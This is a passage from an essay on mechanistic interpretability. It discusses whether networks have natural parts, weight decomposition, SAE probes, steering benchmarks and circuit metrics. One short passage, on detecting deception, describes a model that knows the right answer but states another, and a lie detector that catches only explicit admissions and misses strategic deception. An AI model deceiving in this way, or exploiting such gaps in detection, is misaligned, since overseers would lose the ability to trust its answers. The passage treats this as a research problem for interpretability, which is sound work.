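The two groups differ on how hard the contrived maps are to learn. Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the required interventions, and that even reversible networks with many layers couldn't learn them. This is true of only one algorithm in the study, which stores an exact copy of the first of the four items in the two-pairs task. IIA for that algorithm stayed at about 50%. With 1.28 million training examples, the map scored no more than 55% even on the examples it had trained on, and it passed 99% only when there were 1,000 to memorise. The information is still in the network, but states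 that agree about both comparisons lie so close together that the map has difficulty separating them.

For the other algorithms, reversible networks learned the maps well enough to produce the results above, including 100% in random language models. Some maps were harder to learn. In one model, training made no progress for about 2,000 steps before the map suddenly improved, and for one of five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, the researchers never found a good map. But "strikingly difficult" is too strong a description of the whole study, and difficulty alone can't be relied on to rule out contrived maps.

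### Which new inputs?

In one experiment, testing on new names did much better at separating a model that had learned the task from one that had learned nothing, without any restriction to linear maps. Sutter and colleagues' main experiment used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could appear in both. When they repeated it with separate sets of names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the 410-million-parameter model with random weights, even with complex maps. For the trained model, non-linear maps still gave perfect IIA and linear ones did fairly well.

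Better predictions also give some support to linear maps. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables in a model solving problems such as whether a price lies between two numbers. They could then better predict whether the model would still answer correctly when the problem changed in an irrelevant way, such as giving the price in Turkish lira.

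Most proposed algorithms fit a model on only some inputs, so it also helps to know which ones. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a method that groups the inputs a model answers correctly by whether swaps between them work as the algorithm predicts. A classifier then learns to extend this grouping to new inputs. The resulting explanation includes a claim about which inputs it covers, and testing further inputs can prove that claim wrong.

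However, the new inputs have to differ in kind from those used to train the map. Every IIA in the three-pairs experiment was measured on fresh random inputs, yet both the expanded and the factored form still scored high with non-linear maps. Testing on fresh examples from the same source can show that a map has memorised its training set, but not that it has learned a contrived rule that works across the whole source.

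Tests of ordinary behaviour also cannot distinguish some rival algorithms. The expanded and factored forms give the same answer on every possible input, so they predict an untouched network's answers equally well. However, they predict different effects when part of the network fails. If further training left one of the expanded form's two stored results stuck at "false", the network would still answer "true" whenever the other was true. If either of the factored form's stored results were stuck at "false", the network would always answer "false". Researchers who want to know how a network will break or change as it learns therefore have a reason to distinguish the two algorithms, even if someone who only needs its answers does not.

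## Is there evidence that networks have natural parts after all?

Sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and interchange interventions have all produced more than one way to divide a network, but a network might still have natural parts that these methods blur or miss. One argument is that any network that performs well on new inputs must contain real structure, and a recent method is meant to find that structure in the weights.

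### Why a network that generalises should have structure inside

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a trained network already contains explanations of its own behaviour, and that the researcher's job is to extract them. They call this the Explanatory View in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

The argument starts from compression. A record of a pendulum's position at every moment for an hour is a long list of numbers, but an equation and a starting position can replace it. A system has structure, in this sense, if such a shorter description exists. The world has structure, and training data inherit some of it. A network that had only memorised its examples would have no basis for handling new ones, and networks trained on randomised data do memorise without learning to generalise. So a network that does well on new inputs must have learned some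 of this structure, which must be somewhere inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal description of this learned structure the network's "ur-explanation".

They add a version of the "no miracles" argument, which Hilary Putnam and other philosophers have used to defend the reality of things like electrons. Theories that include electrons make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if nothing like electrons existed. Neural networks also make accurate new predictions, so their representations probably correspond to something real. The argument also applies to the researcher's explanation of the network. If that explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm it, it would be a strange coincidence if the network were doing something else.

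This is a good reason to expect structure, and it counts against the extreme view that researchers can project any parts they like onto a network. It doesn't show that the structure has only one correct description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the ur-explanation is unique, but the appendix they cite is almost entirely an argument that it exists. Their own pendulum example shows the difference between these claims. A physicist can derive the pendulum's motion from forces, including the pull of the rod, or from energy, without using the rod's pull at all. Both descriptions compress the same list of positions and make the same predictions.

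Their standard of success doesn't pick out one description either. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. A complete record of the network's arithmetic is perfectly faithful by this definition, but they reject it as a good explanation because it isn't concise. The choice between descriptions therefore depends largely on concision, and whether a network has one right decomposition depends partly on whether it has one shortest description.

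### Dividing the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports the most direct attempt to find such a description in a language model. Most of the core work came from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the team includes Lee Sharkey, who had earlier written about carving networks at their joints. The method divides the network's weights into pieces, which avoids a problem with SAEs. An SAE is a new network with a different design, so it may compute things in ways the original couldn't, whereas any combination of pieces of the weights is still a possible setting of the original network.

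The smallest piece is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far its input points along one direction, and writes that amount along another:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad Wx \approx \sum_c (v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

Here $v_c$ is the direction that piece $c$ reads and $u_c$ is the direction it writes. The team calls these pieces subcomponents, because a full component might combine several of them from different matrices. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

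Any matrix can be written as a sum of this kind in endless ways, so the team imposes four requirements:

1. *The pieces add up to the original weights.* A remainder absorbs whatever they miss, and training keeps it small.
2. *Few pieces matter on any one input.*
3. *The other pieces can go, in any combination.* Every set of pieces that includes the important ones should give the network's usual output.
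4. *Each piece is simple.* Without this, someone could call the whole network one big piece and stop there.

To enforce the second and third requirements, a helper network reads the activations and gives each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. The method then replaces the weights with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

This description leaves out the remainder, which the method also switches on and off. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training penalises high importances and any change in the model's predictions as the strengths vary.

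There are too many combinations of strengths to try them all, so the team tries some at random and finds others with an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the permitted combination that does the most damage. Earlier versions of the method used only random combinations, which can easily miss a rare harmful one.

The fourth requirement needs its own penalty because two unrelated mechanisms can add up to a single rank-one matrix if the network never uses them on the same input. The team saw signs of this in subcomponents that did one job when the input pointed along the read direction and a different job when it pointed the opposite way. The penalty is therefore slightly higher for one subcomponent that matters half the time than for two that each matter a quarter of the time.

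### Why free ablation should prevent splitting

A larger SAE tends to replace general latents with more specific ones. The third requirement should prevent this in subcomponents, and a network with one weight can show why.

Suppose the weight is 1, so the output equals the input. Someone claims that this weight is two mechanisms, one for pictures of cats and one for pictures of dogs. They give each mechanism a weight of 1 and add a remainder of −1 to keep the total at 1. Only the cat mechanism is supposed to matter when the input is a picture of a cat.

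| Pieces switched on | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | Correct |
| Cat, dog and remainder | 1 | Correct |
| Cat and dog | 2 | Twice too large |
| Cat and remainder | 0 | Nothing |

An experimenter who always removed the unimportant pieces together would see only the first two rows and find nothing wrong. Removing them separately shows that the split is false, because the dog piece acts on cats too. The split would pass this test if the network really had weights that responded to dogs and ignored cats. The same test would also expose the extreme case, in which a decomposition has a separate piece for every training example and reproduces every answer without reflecting how the network works.

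The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces is enough for one prompt and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should give the right answer to both, since extra pieces do no harm.

### Results from a small language model

The team applied the method to a four-layer Transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices. The method used about 10,000 of them, and on average only 205 mattered at any one position.

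They then repeated the decomposition with room for half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. The number in use, by a slightly different count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. The number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This is the best evidence in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the method finds parts the network already had.

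A second comparison is less impressive than it looks. In a small transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in a larger transcoder, which suggests splitting, while the figure for subcomponents was only 2.7%. But a subcomponent with no close match also counts as unsplit, and separate runs of the method don't match very well. The team measured this by averaging the similarity between each piece in one run and the most similar piece in a run with another random seed.

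| What they compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Write directions of subcomponents | 0.48 |
| Read directions of subcomponents | 0.52 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.35–0.44 |
| Transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.61–0.81 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read directions multiplied by that of their write directions. A similarity of 0.53 on each side therefore gives only 0.28. The figure is also far above the 0.01 that the team measured before training. Still, the runs agree on the number of subcomponents but not on most of the subcomponents themselves. If there were one list of parts and the method reliably found it, the figure would be close to 1. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raised it only to 0.32, although the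 team hadn't tuned the grouping carefully.

The team doubts that there is a single correct set of components. They think there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all of them faithful to the network. They say that components with all the required properties would be strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that this depends on first accepting the philosophical position that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

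The decomposition is also only approximate. With just the important subcomponents switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training. This is a respectable result for a whole model, since an SAE with 16 million latents scored 10% on this measure when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though the two models may not be comparable. The results against an adversary are more worrying. When it had 20 steps to search for a harmful combination, the model's predictions changed moderately, with a divergence of 0.83 on a standard measure. With 160 steps, the divergence was 25. The argument against splitting relies on the third requirement, which held here only against a fairly weak adversary. The team doesn't want complete robustness, because a strong enough adversary can add up tiny effects from many idle subcomponents, but they think the method could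 be much more robust than it is now.

The subcomponents did hold up well when the test changed. They raised the original model's prediction error by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three versions of the test. Some transcoders were trained to replace MLP blocks while receiving accurate inputs from the original model. They raised the error by 0.18 at best when tested the same way, but by about 3 when each transcoder received the errors of the ones before it. We should expect this if transcoders partly learn to suit a particular test, while the subcomponents contain more of the original computation.

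#### Parts that cross the designers' boundaries

In the model's second attention layer, one of the six heads gives most of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would usually call it "the previous-token head". The decomposition instead has a pair of subcomponents, one on the query side and one on the key side, that directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, whereas removing most of the others hardly changed it. When the team subtracted the pair's contribution on individual prompts, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had a fair amount of it.

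The method treats all the heads in a layer as one matrix, so nothing discourages a subcomponent from spreading across them. The spread alone would therefore be weak evidence that a working part spans several heads. The removals are better evidence, and they suggest that the boundaries the designers drew between heads divide a working part.

#### Editing one part by hand

Several subcomponents in the third layer's MLP block respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. The team kept the read direction of one of these subcomponents and replaced its write direction with the direction that makes the letter "o" more likely. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

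They compared this with LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small addition to its weights. LoRA with 947 examples did better than the hand edit, with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby text but more on text in general. The team calls the example cherry-picked because they chose a task that seemed to have a few subcomponents dedicated to it. The edit is good evidence that this subcomponent has roughly the role they attributed to it, but another division of the same matrix might have allowed an equally good edit.

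### Modules that single neurons hide

Networks could also have natural parts on a much larger scale than a rank-one matrix. Neuropsychologists look for such parts in the brain with double dissociations, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, apply this idea to artificial networks at three levels. At the first level, the two abilities might depend on separate sets of neurons. At the second, they might depend on separate perpendicular subspaces that can be found by rotating the axes. At the third, the subspaces need not be perpendicular, and finding them might take a more general linear map, with a limit on how much it can stretch the space. Each level includes the one before as a special case.

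Their clearest results come from recurrent networks with 256 neurons, trained on 11 tasks from cognitive neuroscience. One task is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. The score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the difference is negative. For example, if the intended drops are 60 and 50 percentage points and the unintended drops are 10 and 5, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

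| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh are two choices for the simple nonlinear function that each neuron applies. With softplus, the neurons themselves are reasonable parts for this pair of tasks. With tanh they are useless, and anyone who examined only neurons would have concluded that the network had no modules. (The softplus score falls slightly from 0.73 to 0.70 even though every rotation is also a linear map, so the search doesn't always find the best division.)

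They also looked for separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for grammar and meaning in language models. In one image model, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace did. When they used sets of neurons instead of subspaces, the ratio was only 1.1. The language models showed a similar pattern. But these tests only measure which inputs lie close together. According to the abstract, the subspaces dissociate under ablation, but only the recurrent networks were tested this way. The other results show that the information is separable, but not whether later layers use it separately.

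In all these experiments, the researchers chose the two functions first and then trained a map to separate them. The separation could have failed, so success is some evidence that the distinction exists in the networks. Saha and colleagues also report control experiments to address the worry that a flexible map could create the separation by itself. But another pair of functions might separate just as well, into subspaces that cut across the first two. For example, a real boundary between content and style doesn't rule out one between animals and buildings.

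### Networks that do not come apart

If researchers could divide every network equally well, they would learn little about a network from a successful division. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, therefore treat divisibility as a property that a network may or may not have. They define it for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and set two conditions.

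The first is that the parts, working together, must nearly always give the same answer as the original network on inputs close to a boundary between classes, where a tiny change would alter the answer. Lee and colleagues focus on these inputs because two networks can be equally accurate on ordinary test data and still behave quite differently near the boundaries. They find such inputs by taking two that receive different answers and repeatedly halving the distance between them.

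The second condition is that each part is clearly smaller than the whole network and overlaps little with the others. If one part uses 40 neurons, another uses 50, and they share 30, they use 60 different neurons in total, so their overlap is 30/60, or 0.5. Without this condition, several copies of the complete network would count as a perfect decomposition.

One way to look for a division is to make one part for each class and learn which neurons or channels that part doesn't need, leaving the weights unchanged. Language Transformers largely kept their behaviour near the boundaries, but vision models often didn't. This gives some support to the idea of natural parts, because the same procedure worked on some networks and failed on others, so its success depends on more than the researcher's wish to find parts.

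The failure of the vision models does not necessarily contradict the neat separation of content and style, because the two studies looked for different kinds of parts. Lee and colleagues looked for sets of neurons or channels, and Saha and colleagues also found almost no separation at that level. An image classifier may also use the same fur detector for cats and dogs, in which case it would do badly on a test for class-specific parts even though it has good shared ones. The researchers also have to choose how much disagreement and overlap to allow, and several different divisions of the same network may meet their conditions.

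### Unique by which standard?

The four requirements for dividing weights can pick out one answer in some networks and leave a tie in others. Take a matrix that copies a two-dimensional plane of activations unchanged. If the inputs lie only along two perpendicular directions, the best choice is one subcomponent for each, because then only one of them matters on any input. But if the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, any two perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1 do equally well, because within the plane

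$$aa^\top + bb^\top = I$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves everything as it is. Turning the axes changes both subcomponents and none of the average scores. As with the circle of weekdays in GPT-2, the plane is the natural part and the axes are arbitrary.

Redundancy produces a different kind of tie, as it did for circuits. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce an answer, the requirements don't determine which one counts as important. Two researchers could then agree on the list of parts and still disagree about which part the network relied on for that answer.

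The requirements also involve choices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that its penalty for complicated pieces may not be the best one, and that the field has no general measure of how simple a piece is. An obvious candidate is minimum description length, the principle that the best description of some data is the shortest. The length includes both the dictionary and the messages written with it, so a dictionary with an entry for everything isn't automatically the best. Anyone can count the bits, but the count depends on the language chosen for the description.

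One of the two earlier dictionaries for three colours and three shapes has six entries, and the other has nine compounds such as "blue square". In this example, each entry takes 100 bits to write down.

| | Six entries | Nine compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 600 bits | 900 bits |
| Each object, if messages list entries from the dictionary | 2 × log₂6 = 5.17 bits | log₂9 = 3.17 bits |
| Each object, if messages have a slot for colour and a slot for shape | 2 × log₂3 = 3.17 bits | log₂9 = 3.17 bits |

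In the language that lists entries, the compounds give the shorter description once there are more than 150 objects. When the same objects are described in the language with slots, the six entries always give a description 300 bits shorter.

Someone who believes in natural parts has a good reply. A standard theorem says that for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however much data there is. That number is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. In the example, a description in the first language could begin by defining slots for colour and shape, and then use them. If the definition takes fewer than 300 bits, the six entries give the shorter description in both languages.

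If the translator takes more than 300 bits, the compound dictionary still gives the shorter description in the first language. More data won't change this, because each additional object takes 3.17 bits with either dictionary, but more colours and shapes will. With 30 of each, the separate dictionary has 60 entries and the compound one has 900, a difference of 84,000 bits, which is more than any reasonable translator would take. Minimum description length can therefore favour one division almost regardless of the description language when that division gives a much shorter description than its rivals. It can't do so when the lengths are close, and nobody has shown how close they are for the best divisions of a language model.

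The choice of language has visible effects in the Goodfire team's own work. To group subcomponents into components, they charge a fee each time a component matters: $\log_2 k$ bits to say which of the $k$ components it is, plus $\alpha$ times the number of rank-one pieces in it. If two subcomponents matter equally often, and $q$ is the chance that one matters when the other does, merging them shortens the description if

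$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

With 10,000 components, setting $\alpha$ to 1 merges any pair that coincides more than about 13% of the time, while setting it to 10 merges only pairs that coincide more than about 60% of the time. Two subcomponents that coincide 40% of the time therefore count as one part when $\alpha$ is 1 and as two when it is 10. The team explains $\alpha$ by imagining one reader who already has the dictionary and wants to follow the model across a whole dataset, and another who has to understand a single input from scratch. A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to the second reader.

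Grouping parts that work together gives mechanists an answer to Franklin-Hall's quarter-neuron. The four quarters are active on exactly the same occasions, so they should count as one part. But the neuron's sodium channels and sacs of neurotransmitter are also active whenever it passes on a signal, so the same rule would merge them into one part. The rule finds things that a system uses separately, which aren't always what biologists or interpretability researchers mean by parts.

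The team points out another problem with these descriptions. Their length is the number of bits needed to specify the weights that matter on an input, but researchers want a short account of the computation those weights perform. The weights in one set could interact simply, while those in another set with an equally long description interact in a very complicated way.

### What agreement between methods would show

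Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of estimating how many molecules there are in a given amount of a substance. The methods relied on phenomena as different as the jiggling of small particles in water and the blue of the sky, yet they gave roughly the same number. This agreement would have been very hard to explain if molecules didn't exist.

Agreement between methods would be strong evidence that a neural network has natural parts, as long as the methods could go wrong in different ways. Two runs of one method with different random seeds don't meet this condition. The two kinds of transcoder that the Goodfire team trained learned similar output directions, but both were trained to reproduce activations with as few latents as possible, so both could learn a single latent for "blue square" even if the network represents blue and square separately.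 A match between transcoder latents and pieces of the weights would be stronger evidence, although the methods that find them both still favor few active parts and usually learn from the same kind of text.

The subspaces that Saha and colleagues found offer a more independent check, because their training doesn't reward sparsity. One could divide the weights of their tanh network into subcomponents and see which ones matter to each task. If the subcomponents that matter to a task mostly wrote to that task's subspace, two quite different procedures would have found the same boundary. Running both on an untrained network would show how much agreement to expect from the methods alone.

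Saha and colleagues also compared their subspaces with recordings from human brains. The style subspace predicted activity better in early visual areas, and the content subspace did so in higher visual areas. This suggests that the distinction matters in more than one visual system. It is weaker evidence that the artificial network uses content and style separately, because a subspace can predict brain activity even if later layers don't use it.

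If several methods found the same parts, that would be better evidence that those parts are real than that they are the only real ones. Perrin's results convinced physicists that gases consist of molecules, but physicists still accepted that molecules contain atoms and that weather systems are real. Similarly, some methods might agree on large subspaces while others agree on smaller pieces that cut across them. To show that only one division is right, researchers would also need evidence that equally reasonable criteria don't lead to a different one.

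## How do research aims select a level and a decomposition?

Explanatory pluralists say that researchers should choose how to divide a network according to their aims. This advice is empty unless an aim can help them select some parts over others. Since at least 1980, philosophers of science have been working on how it could.

### Explanations as answers to questions

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and pointed out that people can use the same words to ask different questions. Suppose a language model is given "The capital of Kazakhstan is" and continues with "Astana". Someone who asks why may mean "Why Astana and not Tashkent?" (the capital of Uzbekistan), "Why not Almaty?" (Kazakhstan's largest city and a former capital) or "Why not the tenge?" (Kazakhstan's currency). Van Fraassen called the alternatives the speaker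 has in mind the contrast class.

The contrast changes which parts of the network belong in the explanation. Whatever represents the country explains why the model says Astana rather than Tashkent, but not why it says Astana rather than the tenge. That depends on whatever represents the kind of thing the sentence asks for. To explain why the model says Astana rather than Almaty, a researcher has to find out what it learned about Kazakhstan's cities.

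In van Fraassen's theory, a question also comes with a relevance relation, which determines what can count as an answer. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that he put no limits on this relation. An astrologer could declare the positions of the planets relevant and have a good explanation by the theory's standards. For neural networks, an obvious repair is to count only causes that researchers can test by intervention.

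Potochnik's *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) gives a reason why no single level or decomposition suits every research aim. Every phenomenon has more causes than a person can keep track of, so scientists pick out one causal pattern and knowingly misdescribe the rest, for example by treating a population of animals as infinite. Which misdescriptions are harmless depends on the question. An experimenter who replaces the outputs of 143 of GPT-2 small's heads with averages to study the remaining one is treating those heads as if they did the same thing on every input. This is reasonable for studying what one head can do alone, but not for studying how the model copes with damage, because the backup heads change what they do when other heads are damaged.

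Sandra Mitchell argues that scientists need to combine the resulting partial models to explain a particular case. Biologists have explained the division of labour in insect colonies by genetic differences between workers, by learning, and by each worker's position in the nest. These models don't contradict one another, because each describes what would happen if one factor worked alone. But several factors work at once in a real colony, so no single model is enough to explain it. Williams and colleagues take their explanatory pluralism from Mitchell. In this version of pluralism, researchers who choose a model for one purpose can't ignore the others.

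### From an aim to a choice of parts

These ideas suggest a procedure. Before opening the model, the researcher writes down four things:

1. the phenomenon, and what it contrasts with;
2. the intervention or prediction wanted;
3. the range of inputs that the explanation has to cover;
4. how much error is tolerable, including side effects.

The researcher then looks for the parts responsible for the difference between the phenomenon and its contrast, and stops dividing them once further division no longer improves the result enough to matter.

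Interpretability researchers already choose a contrast whenever they choose the second prompt for an interchange intervention. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe that this prompt largely defines the task. If researchers create it by replacing a name in the "Mary and John" sentence with a random one, the experiment shows how the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than how it produces the right name at all.

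The table applies the procedure to the sentence about Kazakhstan.

| Aim | Contrast | Inputs | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the output | "Astana" or another country's capital | Prompts much like this one | Changes to unrelated answers |
| Predict behaviour | The right capital or a wrong one | Countries and wordings nobody has tried | Wrong forecasts |
| Detect deception | "Almaty" as a lie or as a mistake | Situations that reward lying | Missed lies and false alarms |
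| Edit the weights | "Astana" or "Nur-Sultan", the city's name from 2019 to 2022 | Every later prompt | Damage to other facts |

To steer which country a model assigns to a city, a researcher needs a direction in the residual stream that changes the country and little else, but doesn't need to know how the model computed it. Mueller and colleagues tested something similar by swapping parts of Gemma 2 2B's internal state between prompts about cities. A successful swap had to change a city's country but not its continent or language. At the best layer, swapping directions trained for the purpose succeeded 67% of the time, and swapping selected coordinates of the vector succeeded 65% of the time. Swapping SAE latents succeeded 56% of the time, about the same as copying the whole vector (57%).

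A researcher who wants to predict a model's answers about untested countries needs an algorithm and a statement of where it applies. The model might look up capitals, or it might name the city it most strongly associates with each country. Both rules give the right answer for France and Japan, but the second probably fails for Kazakhstan, Australia and Brazil. The researcher could tell the two rules apart with a few dozen prompts, without looking inside the network. Williams and colleagues recommend this kind of study, which maps edge cases and patterns of breakdown, and they object to treating behavioural methods as inferior to mechanistic ones. The internal parts become important if the model uses both rules and the researcher has to predict which one will determine the answer.

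Behaviour is less useful for detecting deception, because a lying model and a mistaken one can both output "Almaty". A useful description shows whether the model represents Astana as the right answer while giving another. A detector could read this from a part that has no effect on the output, so it doesn't need the parts that steering needs. But it must keep working in situations unlike the ones used to build it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

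Editing a fact for good requires a change to the weights. One approach treats a matrix in an MLP block as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. If $k$ is the key for "the capital of Kazakhstan" and $v$ is the value we want, the simplest edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

The new matrix returns exactly $v$ for $k$. For any other key $k'$, the output changes by the same amount multiplied by the overlap $(k \cdot k') / (k \cdot k)$. If the key for Kyrgyzstan's capital has an overlap of 0.1, its output changes by a tenth of the edit. For this aim, the natural parts are a matrix and its keys, and the damage depends on how much the keys overlap.

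Where a model's knowledge of a fact comes from and where best to put a new fact are different questions, although both seem to be about where the model keeps its facts. Researchers often use causal tracing to look for the layer that stores a fact, testing how much information about it the hidden states at each layer contain. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that these results were statistically unrelated to how well an edit worked. Two popular editing methods do well in early and middle MLP blocks even when tracing identifies other layers. The residual stream may be part of the reason, because a correction can have much the same effect on later components whichever earlier layer adds it.

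### Good at detecting, bad at steering

If the choice of decomposition depends on the research aim, the same parts should do well on some tasks and badly on others. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* with 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept they had 144 training texts, half of which contained it.

They measured detection as the chance that a method would score a text containing the concept higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each output three separate marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these marks, so a zero for any of them makes it zero.

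| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The linear probe came second of twelve methods at detection and second to last at steering. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers,

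$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

where $s$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and $n$ is some unrelated background. The best probe computes $x_1 - x_2$, which removes the background and leaves exactly $s$. But pushing the activation along the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, lowers $x_2$ and so changes the background as well as the concept. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept is $(1, 0)$, which is a noisier detector but a cleaner way to steer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give a similar reason for preferring an SAE's decoder directions to its encoder directions as representations of a concept.

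Choosing SAE latents with the training texts made them much better at detection but slightly worse at steering. But the direction trained for both tasks did fairly well at both, so different aims don't always need different parts. Prompting, which doesn't divide the network at all, did best at steering.

Bad labels explain some of the SAE's poor steering. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled the latents of Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as baseball. They looked for latents whose activity matched a tag and kept the 50 best matches. On several sites, steering with these latents did about as well as LoRA fine-tuning had in AxBench, though worse than prompting. The researchers tested only the concepts with the best matches, so this shows that some latents steer well, but not that a dictionary has a good latent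 for whatever concept a user wants.

One might still expect SAEs to help with detection when data are poor, since a probe that chooses among a few meaningful latents is less likely to learn spurious patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising basketball players' names or front-page headlines. In most of the tests, they simulated a researcher who picked the method that did best on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result.

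With plenty of balanced data, the researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result got slightly worse. SAE probes also gave no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, or up to half of the labels wrong. On eight datasets where the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. One SAE probe had to find the phrase "living room" in sentences, first in one language and then in another. Its eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved its score on the sentences in the second language by 0.024.

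### Finding what nobody thought to look for

In all of these tests, the experimenter knew the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is why SAEs did badly, and that they are much better at discovering concepts nobody has specified. An example is finding out what makes readers click on news headlines. The researcher trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picks the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. According to Peng and colleagues, this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and people rated them as more helpful. (Movva led the headline study, so this isn't an outside assessment.)

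In their other main example, researchers at Anthropic asked a language model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further interventions confirmed it. Someone building a probe would first have had to think to look for a representation of "rabbit" at that point.

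A latent can be useful for discovery despite errors that would make it a bad detector, if researchers can check the finding by other means. For example, a latent for questions in headlines that misses half of them would detect questions poorly. But it can still lead a researcher to suspect that questions attract readers, and the researcher can check this by marking the questions directly, without using the latent.

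One use can also follow the other. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes using SAEs to discover linguistic signs that a machine wrote a text, then building strong classifiers from those signs. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts too. They also note that some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts, in which case success at discovery matters less.

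### One task, two circuits

Circuit researchers have also had two aims in mind, often without separating them. Some want the components that help a model do a task, while others want everything that affects how it does the task, including components that get in the way. Mueller and colleagues start from one measure of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

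Here $m$ is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the alternative, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every component of the network is replaced. Suppose $m$ is 0 for the empty circuit, some components add 5 to it, and others subtract 2, so that the whole network has an $m$ of 3. A circuit with only the helpful components then has an $f$ of 5/3, while one that also includes the harmful components has an $f$ of 1. The first circuit is better for someone who wants to find the parts behind the model's success, and the second is better for someone who wants to reproduce what the model does.

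The benchmark has one score for each aim, and both are averages over circuits of many sizes. The performance score is the average of $f$ (higher is better), and the distance score is the average distance of $f$ from 1 (lower is better).

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report both scores for a range of methods. For "Mary and John" sentences in GPT-2 small, one method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients scored 1.85 for performance and 0.03 for distance. The method must have given different circuits for the two aims, because a single series of circuits with an average of 1.85 would be at least 0.85 away from 1 on average. Presumably it kept the edges with the most positive effects for performance and those with the largest effects of either sign for distance.

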